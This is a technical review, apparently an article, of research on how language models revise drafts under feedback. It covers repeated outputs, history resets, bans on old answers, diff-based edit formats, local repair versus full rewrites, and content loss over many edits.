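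GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 nearly solve these tasks. On length, their first drafts rarely passed, so almost all of their success came from revision. One revision brought their pass rates to 32% and 42%, and three brought both to 84%. They could see their old drafts throughout, so a visible draft doesn't stop a strong model from following a precise critique, at least on tasks like these.

The final scores make some of the weaker models look better at revising than they were, because the scores include cases that the first draft had already solved. Qwen3 1.7B finished at 26.5% on compositional tasks, but eight rounds of revision solved only two more cases out of 480.

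### The same draft in different hands

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a model revises well only because it starts from better drafts. They had Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models revise identical drafts for 240 length tasks. Starting from GLM-4 9B's drafts, Llama reached 85.4% and GLM reached 8.3%. Llama led by 42.5 to 77.1 points across the six comparisons. It scored 76.2% when revising its own drafts, so the other models' drafts were no worse to start from.

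Some of Llama's lead may come from the prompt format, because each model used the chat format it was trained on. In a separate test with plain-text prompts, Llama's score on length tasks fell from 79.0% to 47.7%.

The researchers also measured single edits by asking models to lengthen or shorten the same texts by 1 to 50 words. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time. Qwen3 8B did so 47% of the time and left the word count unchanged in half of its edits. Qwen's internal activity still reflected the request. In a related test, a simple classifier used that activity, recorded just before the model started writing, to identify whether the text was too long or too short with 88% accuracy. This isn't surprising, since the feedback states the direction outright, but it suggests that Qwen's difficulty is in turning the request into an edit.

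### Drafts that come back unchanged

The model returned an exact copy of an earlier draft at least once in 84.8% of failed length runs, 78.7% of failed lexical runs and 90.2% of failed compositional runs. About half of the failed length and lexical runs, and 71% of the failed compositional runs, ended in a *fixed point*, where the last three drafts were identical. Another 8% to 14% ended in a *cycle*, such as drafts A, B, A, B.

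These percentages mostly describe weaker models. The 12 locally run models produced 88% of the length failures, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed only two length tasks. Those 12 also used greedy decoding, which probably made exact copies more common.

Models can start repeating themselves even without a critique. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), when models repeatedly refined their own text, their edits shrank roughly exponentially and the text soon became nearly constant. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models that paraphrase repeatedly tend to end up alternating between two versions. Some of the copying in failed revisions may therefore come from a general tendency of models to repeat themselves when they keep rewriting their own output.

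Repeated outputs are a warning sign that further revisions may fail. Jiang and colleagues looked at length tasks that were still unsolved after four revisions and compared the chances of success in the next four. After adjusting for the current error, the model and several other factors, they found that a run with nothing but repeats had about 5% of the odds of success of a run with none. If the run without repeats had an even chance of success, the other would have a chance of between 4% and 5%.

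More rounds seldom helped runs that had already failed. The researchers continued 144 failed runs from six small models up to round 32. Llama 3.1 8B solved the task in 10 of its 24 runs, but the other five models did so in only 2 of 120, and 19 of those 120 runs filled the context window before reaching round 32.

None of this shows that repetition causes failure, and one experiment suggests that a change that reduces repetition can also reduce success. Jiang and colleagues replaced 11 late layers of Gemma 2 9B with the same layers from a version without instruction training. The share of runs containing a repeat fell by 38.5 percentage points, but success also fell, from 32.5% to 9.6%. This is a crude test, because swapping whole layers damages a model in many ways.

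### Removing the older rounds

A gentler way to interrupt repetition is the history reset. If $h_t$ stands for the earlier drafts and feedback, an ordinary revision comes from

$$p(y \mid x, y_t, c_t, h_t),$$

and a reset empties $h_t$ but keeps the current draft $y_t$ and its feedback $c_t$.

Jiang and colleagues found points in length runs where a model had just repeated an earlier output. They continued each run from that point twice, once with the full history and once after a reset. Both continuations started with the same current draft, feedback and number of remaining revisions. They counted an *escape* if the next draft differed from every earlier one.

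| Model | Cases | Change in escapes | Success with full history | Success after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | +42 points | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| GLM-4 9B | 120 | +49 points | 3.3% | 8.3% |

The reset had a large effect on the next draft, and edits moved the length in the right direction more often. But the reset added only 9 successes for Llama and 6 for GLM, and most runs still failed. The Llama gain is also uncertain, because a difference this large would occur about 6% of the time if the reset did nothing, according to an exact test. The experiment covered only Llama drafts that were too long and GLM drafts that were too short, all from the third revision or later, so these figures may not apply to every stuck run.

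Results on other tasks were less consistent. Across 868 repeated drafts from Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 14B and Falcon-H1 7B, the change in escapes ranged from −61 to +36 points, depending on the model and the task. The change in final success ranged from −1.4 to +6.2 points in eight of the nine model-task combinations, and the ninth had only 11 cases. On tasks that put words in fixed positions, Gemma's escape rate rose 17.8 points after a reset, but its success rate did not change.

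Part of the harm has a simple explanation. Suppose the first revision $y_1$ is an exact copy of the first draft $y_0$. The verifier then gives the same report, so $c_1 = c_0$, and emptying the history leaves

$$p(y \mid x, y_1, c_1, \varnothing) = p(y \mid x, y_0, c_0, \varnothing).$$

When a reset restores the prompt that just produced the copy, a model using greedy decoding will normally copy the draft again, as happened in 199 of 209 such cases. Deleting failed tool calls backfired in Gumaan's experiment for the same reason. Excluding resets that restored the same prompt changed the effect on Qwen3 14B's escapes in sentence-length tasks from −31.7 to +13.0 points. Falcon-H1 7B still escaped less often after a reset on tasks that fix the last word of each sentence, though that result rests on 24 cases.

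A developer using a reset should therefore wait until the run has moved past its first prompt, or use random sampling so that the same prompt can give a different answer. Even then, the reset mainly produces a new draft. In a small test on 60 stuck GLM runs, removing all the history raised the share that stopped repeating from 10% to 67%, but only three runs succeeded, compared with none when the history was kept.

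### New answers that are still wrong

A model that keeps repeating a wrong output has to change it before it can get it right, so it is easy to mistake a new output for a correct one. For example, a summary with a target of 30 words can go from 27 words to 33 and then to 28, missing the target each time.

A bare complaint can also push a model away from a correct answer. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) gave a chemistry model its first answer back with a message saying that it was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers, depending on its stage of training, and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. If a share $q$ of the complaints concern answers that really are wrong, the complaints do more good than harm only when

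$$6q > 22(1-q),$$

or when $q$ is above 79%. With the 32% loss, the threshold is 84%. Even a critic that never made a mistake would have rescued only one wrong answer in 17.

### A critic with the answer key

Word counts are unusual as critiques because they give both the fault and the size of the correction. In *Feedback Friction*, the critic with the correct answers, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote explanations instead, and software replaced the final answer with "[masked]" wherever the critic revealed it.

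Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then much more slowly. After ten rounds, the best models were still 15 to 25 points below their ceiling (the score they would reach if they used all the sound feedback) on the AIME 2024 contest and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. On ordinary five-digit multiplication, where the critic could work from a step-by-step solution, two versions of Claude 3.7 became nearly perfect.

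This feedback was good but not exact. The classifier that Jiang and colleagues used attributed up to 31% of Claude's unsolved problems to faulty feedback, depending on the dataset. Some of the failures labelled as resistance are also debatable. In one example, a multiple-choice question asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, and Llama 4 Scout chose wheat. The critic replied that a different cereal had come first and advised the model to review the historical timeline. Scout then gave the same answer in slightly different words, which is clearly a cosmetic revision. But the critic wasn't allowed to name the right crop, so its advice couldn't help if Scout didn't know the history.

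The models in *Feedback Friction* are also old by current standards. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models on four sets of hard reasoning problems, with a teacher giving several rounds of feedback. GPT-5 did consistently better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but all four models left many problems unsolved.

### Raising the temperature and banning old answers

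Jiang and colleagues tried two ways to stop Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick from repeating their old answers. The first was to start at temperature 0 and raise it by 0.15 each round. The answers became more varied, but accuracy hardly improved because most of the new answers were also wrong.

Confidence may be part of the reason. The published version of *Feedback Friction* estimates a model's confidence by how much its answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. Answers that hardly varied were the most resistant to correction, and raising the temperature moderately is unlikely to produce many alternatives to them. An earlier version of the paper measured confidence by the probability of the answer's words and found no such link, so the result depends on the measure.

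Random sampling made little difference on the length tasks either. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* compared it with greedy decoding on 60 cases. Sampling raised success by 0.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.2 for Gemma 2 9B, but lowered it by 5.0 for Qwen3 14B.

The second method added a ban on repeated answers. Each round, it sampled 25 answers instead of one, discarded those already tried and picked one of the rest at random. This worked better than temperature alone on both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. The ban filtered answers after the model had written them, so the model couldn't ignore it as it can an instruction to avoid old answers.

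To see when a ban helps, let $p$ be the chance that the model gives the correct answer and $b$ the combined chance of all the answers on the banned list. If the system picks among the remaining samples at random, the chance of a correct answer becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-b}.$$

Suppose a model answering a four-option question chooses A 70% of the time, B 20%, C 8% and D 2%, and C is correct. Banning A raises its chance of success from 8% to 27%. Banning A and B raises it to 80%, and banning all three wrong options leaves only the right one. The model can therefore reach the correct answer without using the critique, so a gain on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that it followed the feedback.

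The ban can still fail if the model almost always gives its old answer. When a model chooses A 99% of the time, there is only a 22% chance that at least one of 25 samples will give a different answer. If none does, the system has to return a banned answer, which helps explain why scores stayed below the ceiling even on questions with few options.

Banning earlier outputs barely helps in open-ended writing. A four-sentence summary can be worded in so many ways that any particular version has a tiny probability, so $b$ is close to zero and the chance of success stays at about $p$. The model can also satisfy the ban by changing one word. In the medical example, the cosmetic revision differs from the draft by 13 words, so it would pass even though it still calls the therapy "life-saving".

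A developer could instead ban the claim in any wording. That would remove far more wrong answers, but the filter would have to recognise that "life-saving" and "saves lives" mean the same thing. It would also have to let through a sentence saying that the trial did not measure deaths.

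## Requiring edits in the form of a diff

A diff protocol controls how the model edits instead of banning old answers. The model has to quote the passage to be replaced and supply the new wording, and ordinary software then makes the change.

### How the software applies an edit

Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, the documentation for a tool that Claude models use to edit files, describes a simple version. The model sends the old text and the new text, and the software counts how often the old text occurs in the file, matching every space and indent. What happens next depends on the count:

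- No match: the file stays as it was, and the model gets an error message.
- Several matches: the file stays as it was, and the error message asks for more of the surrounding text.
- One match: the software swaps in the new text and reports success.

The two most common formats for such edits in coding tools are the search-and-replace block and the *unified diff*, which the version-control program Git uses to display changes. Here is one edit to the medical summary in both formats, with each sentence on its own line. It adds the absolute figures requested in the critique.

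```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
The treatment cut hospital stays by 40%.
=======
The treatment cut hospital stays by 40%, from 10 days to 6.
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

```
@@ -1,4 +1,4 @@
 Researchers tested a new treatment in hospital patients with pneumonia.
-The treatment cut hospital stays by 40%.
+The treatment cut hospital stays by 40%, from 10 days to 6.
 Side effects occurred in 3 patients.
 The treatment saves lives.
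```

In the unified diff, a minus sign marks a line to remove and a plus sign marks a line to add. The other lines are unchanged and help locate the edit. The numbers at the top mean the excerpt covers four lines, starting at line 1, in both versions.

Some software uses the line numbers in a diff to find where an edit goes, and some ignores them and searches for the quoted lines. The patch format in OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* has no line numbers. The model normally quotes three lines above and three below each change, and adds the name of the class or function if those lines occur more than once.

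With either format, text outside the edits stays exactly the same. A program can also detect when a model has changed nothing, because the list of edits is empty or the old and new text are identical. But developers have to write that comparison themselves. Anthropic's sample code would report success after replacing a sentence with an exact copy of itself. OpenAI's guide warns the model that its tool always prints "Done!", even when a patch fails.

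The diff format doesn't prevent cosmetic changes, and the cosmetic revision of the summary would pass as four valid edits. Edits to code can also leave the problem unsolved, even when the model is used to fix a real bug. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined failed runs by coding agents and found that, for five capable models, including versions of GPT-5, the agent had edited the right functions in 64% to 69% of the failures but still produced a wrong patch.

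A diff protocol also rules out hiding the draft, because the model has to quote the text it replaces. The old wording can therefore still anchor the new wording.

### Aider and the placeholder comments

The best-known experiment on diff formats dealt with a different fault. In late 2023, GPT-4 Turbo often replaced long stretches of code with comments such as "...include original method body...". Paul Gauthier, who develops Aider, an open-source tool for editing code with language models, built a benchmark to provoke this behavior.

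Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, from December 2023, describes 89 tasks taken from nine popular Python projects. Each required the model to move a long method out of its class and make it a standalone function. This is mostly cutting and pasting, so the new function should contain about as much code as the old method. A script checked that it did, that the class had shrunk by a similar amount, and that the file was still valid Python, but it didn't check whether the program still worked.

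GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks with search-and-replace blocks and 61% with unified diffs. With unified diffs, it left placeholder comments in 4 tasks instead of 12. The pass rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 26% to 59%, even though 28% of the files were too long for its context window. Gauthier also tried telling the model that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000, which lowered the scores with both formats.

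Gauthier argues that a model writing a diff is less likely to leave informal notes for a human reader, because diffs are usually input for a strict program. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and fewer placeholders can account for only part of the gain. The rise from 20% to 61% is about 36 tasks, while only 8 fewer tasks had placeholder comments. Much of the rest may have come from more edits applying correctly. Aider's *Refactoring leaderboard* shows that an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo followed the search-and-replace format on 6.8% of the same tasks and the unified format on 30.7%.

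Aider's results depended on more than the notation. Aider told the model to omit line numbers and then searched for the quoted lines, so its unified diffs worked much like search-and-replace blocks. The prompt also encouraged the model to rewrite whole functions instead of single lines, and editing errors rose by 30% to 50% without that advice.

If the model forgot a comment or got the indentation wrong, Aider's software also tried looser and looser matches until one fitted. Turning this off produced nine times as many editing errors on an older set of exercises. But with loose matching, the software sometimes has to guess which passage an edit applies to.

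Later models mostly lack this habit. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 92.1% of the 89 tasks with search-and-replace blocks. The leaderboard also lists the original GPT-4 Turbo at 50.6% with unified diffs, well below the 61% first reported, and doesn't explain the difference. Aider's *Edit formats* now describes unified diffs as mainly a remedy for the GPT-4 Turbo family. Aider's *Sonnet is the opposite of lazy* (2024) describes nearly the opposite situation, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing more good code than fit in one response.

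### Which formats models can read and write

*Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) tested formats separately from the rest of the coding task, using 1,000 real code changes in five programming languages. In one test, the model received the old code and a diff and had to write the new code. In another, it received both versions and had to write the diff. The table shows the percentage of exact results for six of the models.

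| Model | Applying: unified | Applying: search-and-replace | Writing: unified | Writing: search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95 | 97 | 82 | 94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 96 | 81 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 86 | 94 | 41 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 84 | 92 | 23 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 58 | 75 | 6 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 37 | 54 | 50 | 7 |

Writing diffs was usually harder than applying them, especially for the smaller models. Search-and-replace was better in every case except when GPT-4.1 nano wrote the diffs. Glukhov and colleagues suggest it's easier because each replacement stands alone, while a unified diff also needs correct line counts. Anthropic likewise found string replacement the most reliable of several editing methods when it built a coding agent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it published no figures for the other methods.

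When Glukhov and colleagues replaced the plus and minus signs with the words ADD and DEL, GPT-4.1's score for writing diffs fell from 81% to 8%. Dropping the line numbers instead lowered it to 69%, even though the software ignored the numbers wherever it could. Aider's advice to leave line numbers out therefore doesn't suit every model, though Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better without them.

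These scores measure only how well a model can write a given edit as a diff, because each model had the finished code before it wrote the diff. All the models answered in one pass without extended reasoning, and newer models that reason first may do better.

### When the software finds the wrong place

*Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) tested edit formats without a model. A program took 97 texts with known correct revisions, wrote each revision as an edit in several formats, applied each edit and compared the result with the correct version. Any failure therefore came from the format or the software. The table shows how often the result was correct and the average number of output tokens.

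| Material | Correct: search-and-replace | Correct: unified | Tokens: search-and-replace | Tokens: unified | Tokens: whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose (31) | 81% | 100% | 45 | 67 | 695 |
| Python fixes (33) | 94% | 100% | 38 | 55 | 54 |
| JavaScript fixes (33) | 91% | 100% | 61 | 83 | 104 |

All 11 search-and-replace failures happened because the searched text occurred more than once and the software changed the first occurrence instead of the intended later one. A strict tool like Anthropic's would have rejected the edit and required more context, which takes another attempt but doesn't damage the text. The failure rate of 6% to 19% is therefore partly due to how this software handled repeated text.

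The unified diffs avoided the problem by using line numbers, but they were 38% to 50% longer than the search-and-replace blocks. Liu also compares unified diffs with a format of Liu's own, in which the model lists the lines to copy and writes out only the new text. Liu gives the overhead of unified diffs relative to this format as 17% to 64%, but the range in the paper's detailed results is 37% to 64%.

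Either kind of diff saves many tokens on a long document. On the prose texts, a unified diff took about a tenth as many tokens as writing out the whole text. On the short Python functions, it took slightly more.

The perfect score for unified diffs depends on having the right line numbers, which a program can calculate but a model may get wrong. When Liu randomly shifted the line numbers in the line-copying format by up to one, only 15% of the results were still correct. Software that relies on line numbers alone can put an edit in the wrong place without reporting an error, whereas a strict text search fails visibly.

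A third option is to identify the passage by name. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) let coding agents name the function or class they wanted to change, and the software found it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs, GPT-5-nano ended with an empty patch 46.6% of the time with ordinary text editing and 7.2% of the time with naming. GPT-5-nano also fixed 20.8 percentage points more of the bugs with naming. Stronger models gained only 1.2 to 5.0 points, probably because they seldom failed to locate the text. The software also rejected edits that would break the code's syntax and gave the agents a different way to read files, so naming may not explain the whole gain.

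### Whether the format makes the edit worse

A model that has to quote old text exactly and follow a strict layout might write a worse correction than one that can retype the program. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, the most direct test of this, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the same code edits, each copy in a different format, and averaged the results across several Python benchmarks.

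| What the model learned to write | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The whole program | 57.1% |
| Unified diff located by line number | 33.2% |
| The same, with line numbers printed in the source code | 37.7% |
| Changed lines with just enough surrounding text to identify them | 45.7% |
| Changed lines with at least three lines of surrounding text | 54.4% |
| The whole of each changed function | 57.3% |

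The choice of format made a 24-point difference. The diffs with line numbers nearly always applied, because the software didn't check whether the quoted lines matched, but they often produced broken code. Much of the loss may therefore have come from good corrections applied in the wrong place, though the experiment doesn't separate those from bad corrections.

Replacing whole functions did not reduce accuracy for this model. Compared with writing the whole program, it scored one point higher in a 14B model and 1.4 points lower in DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. However, the model retypes everything inside the function, so only the code outside it is guaranteed to stay the same. The equivalent for prose would be to replace whole paragraphs. A developer who wants the side-effect sentence copied exactly needs smaller edits, which were less accurate in this experiment.

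Large models can fail to produce valid edits in a diff format they weren't trained on. Cheng, Cao and colleagues gave three large models a description and one example of a new diff format, and let them return either a diff in that format or the whole program. GPT-5 made no valid change in 7% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 58%. DeepSeek often wrote a standard unified diff instead, which the software couldn't apply. Requiring a diff can therefore cause the unchanged output it is meant to prevent. A user who sees only the final text can't tell a rejected edit from no edit, so a system should record them separately.

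Gauthier had seen related problems earlier in 2023. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* compared four ways of returning code on 133 Python exercises. Models did worse when they had to put their code inside JSON, a strict data format, than when they returned the whole file as plain text. GPT-3.5 often used the diff format by pasting the whole old file into one half and the whole new file into the other, which takes twice as much text as rewriting the file and does nothing to protect the code from unwanted changes.

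Aider now has a mode that splits the work between two model calls. The first works out the change and describes it in plain words, and the second turns the description into edits. The first call doesn't have to produce the edit format, but the mode requires an extra call, and the second call can still misinterpret the description.

### One edit for each point in the critique

A developer could also require at least one edit for each point in the critique, which would make skipped points easy to see. No published experiment appears to have compared this with an ordinary diff.

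The nearest evidence is about the size of edits. *AT-AT* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrites the instructions for an agent's tools. For OpenCode, a coding agent, the accepted rewrite included advice to make one larger edit instead of many tiny ones in the same region. The system changed several instructions at once, so the result doesn't show that this one helped.

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two agents that fixed the same bug with nearly identical patches. The agent running on DeepSeek-V3 needed a single edit, while the one running on Devstral-Small edited the file line by line and repeated a failed edit twice. This is only one example, but together with Aider's results on larger edits, it suggests that making separate edits for several points about the same sentence could cause more errors.

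Points and edits don't always match one to one. Correcting a sample size in a full trial report could require changes to the abstract, the methods and a table, while one new sentence could address two points. A more flexible rule would be to number the points and have the model label each edit with the points it addresses. For the medical summary, the edit that adds "84" would be labeled 1, and a program could flag any point whose number never appeared.

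The model would also need a way to mark a point in the critique as requiring no change and give a reason. Otherwise, a mistaken critique would force it to alter a correct passage.

A label doesn't prove that an edit makes the requested change. The model could replace "The treatment saves lives" with "The therapy is life-saving" and label that edit as the answer to the third request. An experiment on this rule would therefore have to count how many requests the final text meets, because counting labelled edits would count cosmetic edits as successes.

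## Local repair against rewriting a whole document

A diff leaves the text outside its edits unchanged, which helps only if that text is sound. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (Zou, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) compared local repair with a complete rewrite on outdated summaries. A model summarised the first half of a conversation or news story, and each system then had to produce a correct summary of the whole.

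### Filling in the outdated words

The repair system uses a masked diffusion language model, which fills blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. It works in three steps:

1. A detector reads the full source and the old summary, and scores each token for how likely it is to need changing.
2. Software replaces the highest-scoring tokens with blanks.
3. The diffusion model fills the blanks, using the full source and the surrounding words. All other tokens stay fixed.

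In one example, a draft about battery fires in Australia gave 1,800 fires and three deaths. After later reports, the system changed this to 2,140 fires and eight deaths.

To train the detector, the researchers blanked out parts of good summaries and their sources, then had the diffusion model fill the gaps in the summaries. The model had only part of each source, so many of its replacements were fluent but wrong. The detector learned to flag words that differed from the original summary, although some of those were harmless paraphrases.

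Llama 3 8B wrote the complete rewrite from the full source, without seeing the old summary. The comparison also included DCR (detect, critique, refine), an ordinary revision system that finds faulty sentences, writes feedback on them and revises the summary. The tests used 1,500 conversations from the DialogSum benchmark and 500 synthetic news stories from StreamSum, in which later reports overturn earlier ones.

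| Version | DialogSum: support | DialogSum: text changed | StreamSum: support | StreamSum: text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old summary | 0.851 | 0% | 0.543 | 0% |
| Local repair | 0.879 | 9% | 0.690 | 31% |
| DCR | 0.865 | 13% | 0.717 | 27% |
| Complete rewrite | 0.826 | 77% | 0.860 | 87% |

"Support" is AlignScore, an automatic estimate from 0 to 1 of how well the full source backs up the summary. Local repair scored best on the conversations, and rewriting scored best by a wide margin on the news stories.

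The DialogSum result is less favourable to local repair than it looks, because a summary can score well by leaving out everything that happened later. GPT-5.6 Terra rated how well each summary covered the later part of the conversation on a scale from 0 to 2, and repaired summaries averaged 0.54 while new ones averaged 1.96. But the new summaries introduced more unsupported claims, averaging 0.49 per summary compared with 0.33 for repaired ones.

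The detector's choice of which words to blank also mattered less than the design suggests. On DialogSum, blanking random words in the same summaries raised support to 0.873, about four fifths of the full gain. The choice of which summaries to repair mattered more. The system changed only the quarter that the detector rated most in need of repair, and support fell to 0.858 when it repaired all of them instead.

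### Results by type of change

Zou and colleagues also broke down the StreamSum scores by what had changed in the story:

| Main change | Stories | Old summary | Local repair | Complete rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number | 206 | 0.531 | 0.691 | 0.853 |
| The outcome | 235 | 0.556 | 0.691 | 0.863 |
| Who was responsible | 19 | 0.518 | 0.647 | 0.878 |
| A market or financial result | 16 | 0.509 | 0.696 | 0.845 |
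| The status of something | 10 | 0.533 | 0.688 | 0.938 |

The paper concludes that rewriting is better when new evidence changes the meaning of the whole event, and that local repair suits targeted corrections and cases where preserving the old text matters. The scores support the conclusion about rewriting but cast doubt on the one about targeted corrections. Local repair should have come close to rewriting when the main change was a number, but it trailed by 0.16, almost as much as when the outcome was reversed (0.17).

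This is probably because few of these stories change only one fact. One of the researchers checked ten StreamSum summaries by hand and found an average of 3.7 outdated claims in the old versions. Local repair left 1.7 and rewriting left none. The benchmark also favours large changes, because its builders preferred stories whose final summary had little support in the early reports. To handle these changes, the repair system could blank up to 64 tokens, roughly half of a typical summary, so its repairs were often not very local.

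Local repair still changed much less text, which matters when people have already read or edited the summary. But it didn't always save time. On StreamSum, the version in the tables took 7.7 seconds per summary, the same as rewriting. A one-pass version took 0.3 seconds, but its support score was only 0.635.

### What a complete rewrite loses

Rewriting a short summary from its source puts few correct statements at risk, but a long research report contains many more. The agents that search the web and write such reports usually produce a whole new report when a user asks for a change.

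In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five report-writing agents feedback about one point that their report had missed or only partly covered. The agents fixed it more than 90% of the time, but on average the new report covered 31% of the previously covered points less well or not at all. Even when the feedback only asked for formatting changes, such as adding bullet points, coverage of 21% of them got worse.

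Passing the job to a separate model, chosen for its ability to follow instructions, reduced this damage from 30% to 11% for OpenAI's agent and from 26% to 10% for DR Tulu, an open agent. Turning the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan reduced it to 16% and 14%, respectively. But for OpenAI's agent, the share of cited claims that their sources supported still fell by 26 points with the edit plan and 30 with the separate model, compared with 22 with neither method.

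Whether a rewrite is worth these losses depends partly on how good the draft already is. Suppose a report meets a share $p$ of its requirements. A rewrite fixes a share $i$ of the unmet ones and breaks a share $b$ of the rest. The report improves when

$$i(1-p) > bp, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{i}{i+b}.$$

*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that follow this pattern. The agent tested rewrites its report from scratch each time it gets feedback on gaps in its research. In GPT-4.1's first revision, $i$ was 37% and $b$ was 17%, so the threshold was 69%. The original report met 52% of its requirements, and the rewrite met 62%.

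In the second revision, $i$ fell to 27% and $b$ rose to 24%, so the threshold dropped to 54%. The report was already above that level, and the rewrite lowered its score to 59%. DeepSeek V4 Flash broke only 9% of the requirements it had met, and its second revision still improved its report. A reviser therefore has to be much more careful not to break met requirements when the draft is already good.

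### A set of notes that collapsed

The losses can also be sudden. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied agents that keep notes on what they learn and use them in later tasks. In one system, a model rewrote all the notes after each task. At step 60, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite reduced them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

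The researchers call this *context collapse* and explain that a model asked to rewrite a large body of text tends to compress it. *APRES* reports the same problem with research papers. The example comes from a single run. A simple length check would have caught it, but would miss a rewrite that dropped only one important note.

Their own system, ACE, stores the notes as separate items, each with an identifier, a short piece of advice, and counts of how often the advice helped or did harm. After a task, one model call works out what the agent should learn, and another turns the lessons into a few new or changed items. Ordinary software then merges these into the collection, so the model never has to reproduce the other items. A later step removes near-duplicates.

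Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the system with and without these itemised updates, using DeepSeek-V3.1. The agent's average score on two measures of task completion was 53.3% without notes, 56.9% with notes that it rewrote in full and 70.3% with itemised updates. Most of the benefit of keeping notes therefore depended on not rewriting them in full.

This is strong evidence for local edits when a text consists of independent items, such as pieces of advice, because deleting one rarely makes another false. In an argument, by contrast, a sentence often depends on the sentences around it.

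Frequent small updates can also do damage. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles it could solve without notes. The model wrote notes from correct solutions and then tried the puzzles again. It still solved all 19 when it wrote the notes from the whole set at once, but when it updated them after every puzzle, its accuracy fell to 53% by the tenth round.

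They count ACE among the systems that update too often. In their test with Qwen3.5-27B on the same benchmark of agent tasks, ACE scored 65% without correct answers to learn from and 76% with them. The model scored 66% with no notes and 73% with summarised logs of past attempts. For document revision, this suggests keeping the original source and occasionally rebuilding from it instead of repeatedly patching the latest version.

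### Sentences that depend on a corrected fact

A local correction can leave other sentences false. Suppose a document says that a treatment cut hospital stays from 10 days to 6, and later says that it cut them by 40%. If the trial report is corrected to say 8 days, an editor could change the 6 to 8 but miss the 40%, which should now be 20%.

*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tests whether models find these dependent statements. In one of its papers, the number of documents in a dataset changes from 215 to 80. The paper also describes the dataset as "medium-scale", "neither tiny nor sprawling" and "a few hundred items", so all three descriptions have to change. The benchmark contains 122 such edits to synthetic research papers, and an edit affects about 16 dependent sentences on average.

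The main measure, Edit-Ripple Adherence, is the share of these sentences that the model corrects:

$$\mathrm{ERA} = \frac{\text{dependent sentences correctly updated}}{\text{dependent sentences that need an update}}.$$

Models were nearly perfect when a sentence repeated the old number or used a standard label such as "medium-scale". On the 461 harder cases, where the wording was indirect, five models scored between 0.148 and 0.705, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest. The scoring slightly understates its performance because it gave no credit for 17 sentences the model had correctly deleted. Most of the model's real failures were sentences it returned unchanged.

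These models wrote out the entire paper, so a diff format can't explain the failures. A model can reproduce a whole document and still make only local edits. On a second set of papers, one model returned only the changed sentences, but it was compared with different models, so the results don't show which format works better.

Writing a short plan before editing lowered Opus's score on the harder cases from 0.705 to 0.555, whereas edit plans had protected existing content in the research reports. A plan may keep a model focused on the places it lists, which protects everything else but also leaves dependent sentences unchanged if the plan doesn't list them. Kruthof suggests several explanations of this kind but didn't test them.

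The papers in the benchmark are artificial, but the problem is probably common in real ones. A model classified 37% of 199 recent papers on language-model benchmarks and datasets as containing descriptions that depended on a specific figure.

### Many edits to the same document

Small losses add up when a model works on a document repeatedly. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of real documents from 52 fields. Each task has a matching task that undoes it. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type, then merges them back into date order. A perfect editor would recover the original content, so the researchers can measure the damage without writing a reference answer for every task.

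After ten of these round trips (20 edits), Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 81% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73% and GPT-5.4 71.5%, an average loss of about 25%. After a single round trip, they had lost only 3% to 6%. About 80% of the damage came from round trips in which a model lost at least 10 points. The strongest models usually garbled content instead of deleting it, which makes the damage harder to notice.

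Longer documents degraded more. GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens after 20 edits, but only 60% of those ten times as long. Python code was an exception, and most models preserved it almost perfectly. The models all date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The tested version of GPT-4o, from November 2024, preserved only 15%.

Four GPT models scored 6 points lower on preservation, on average, when they had tools to read and write files and run code. But this is weak evidence about diffs, because the models often used the tools to write out whole files. GPT-5.4 did so in about half of its edits, and GPT-4.1 in three quarters. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* adds that the simplified setup doesn't represent the systems that companies build for specific kinds of work.

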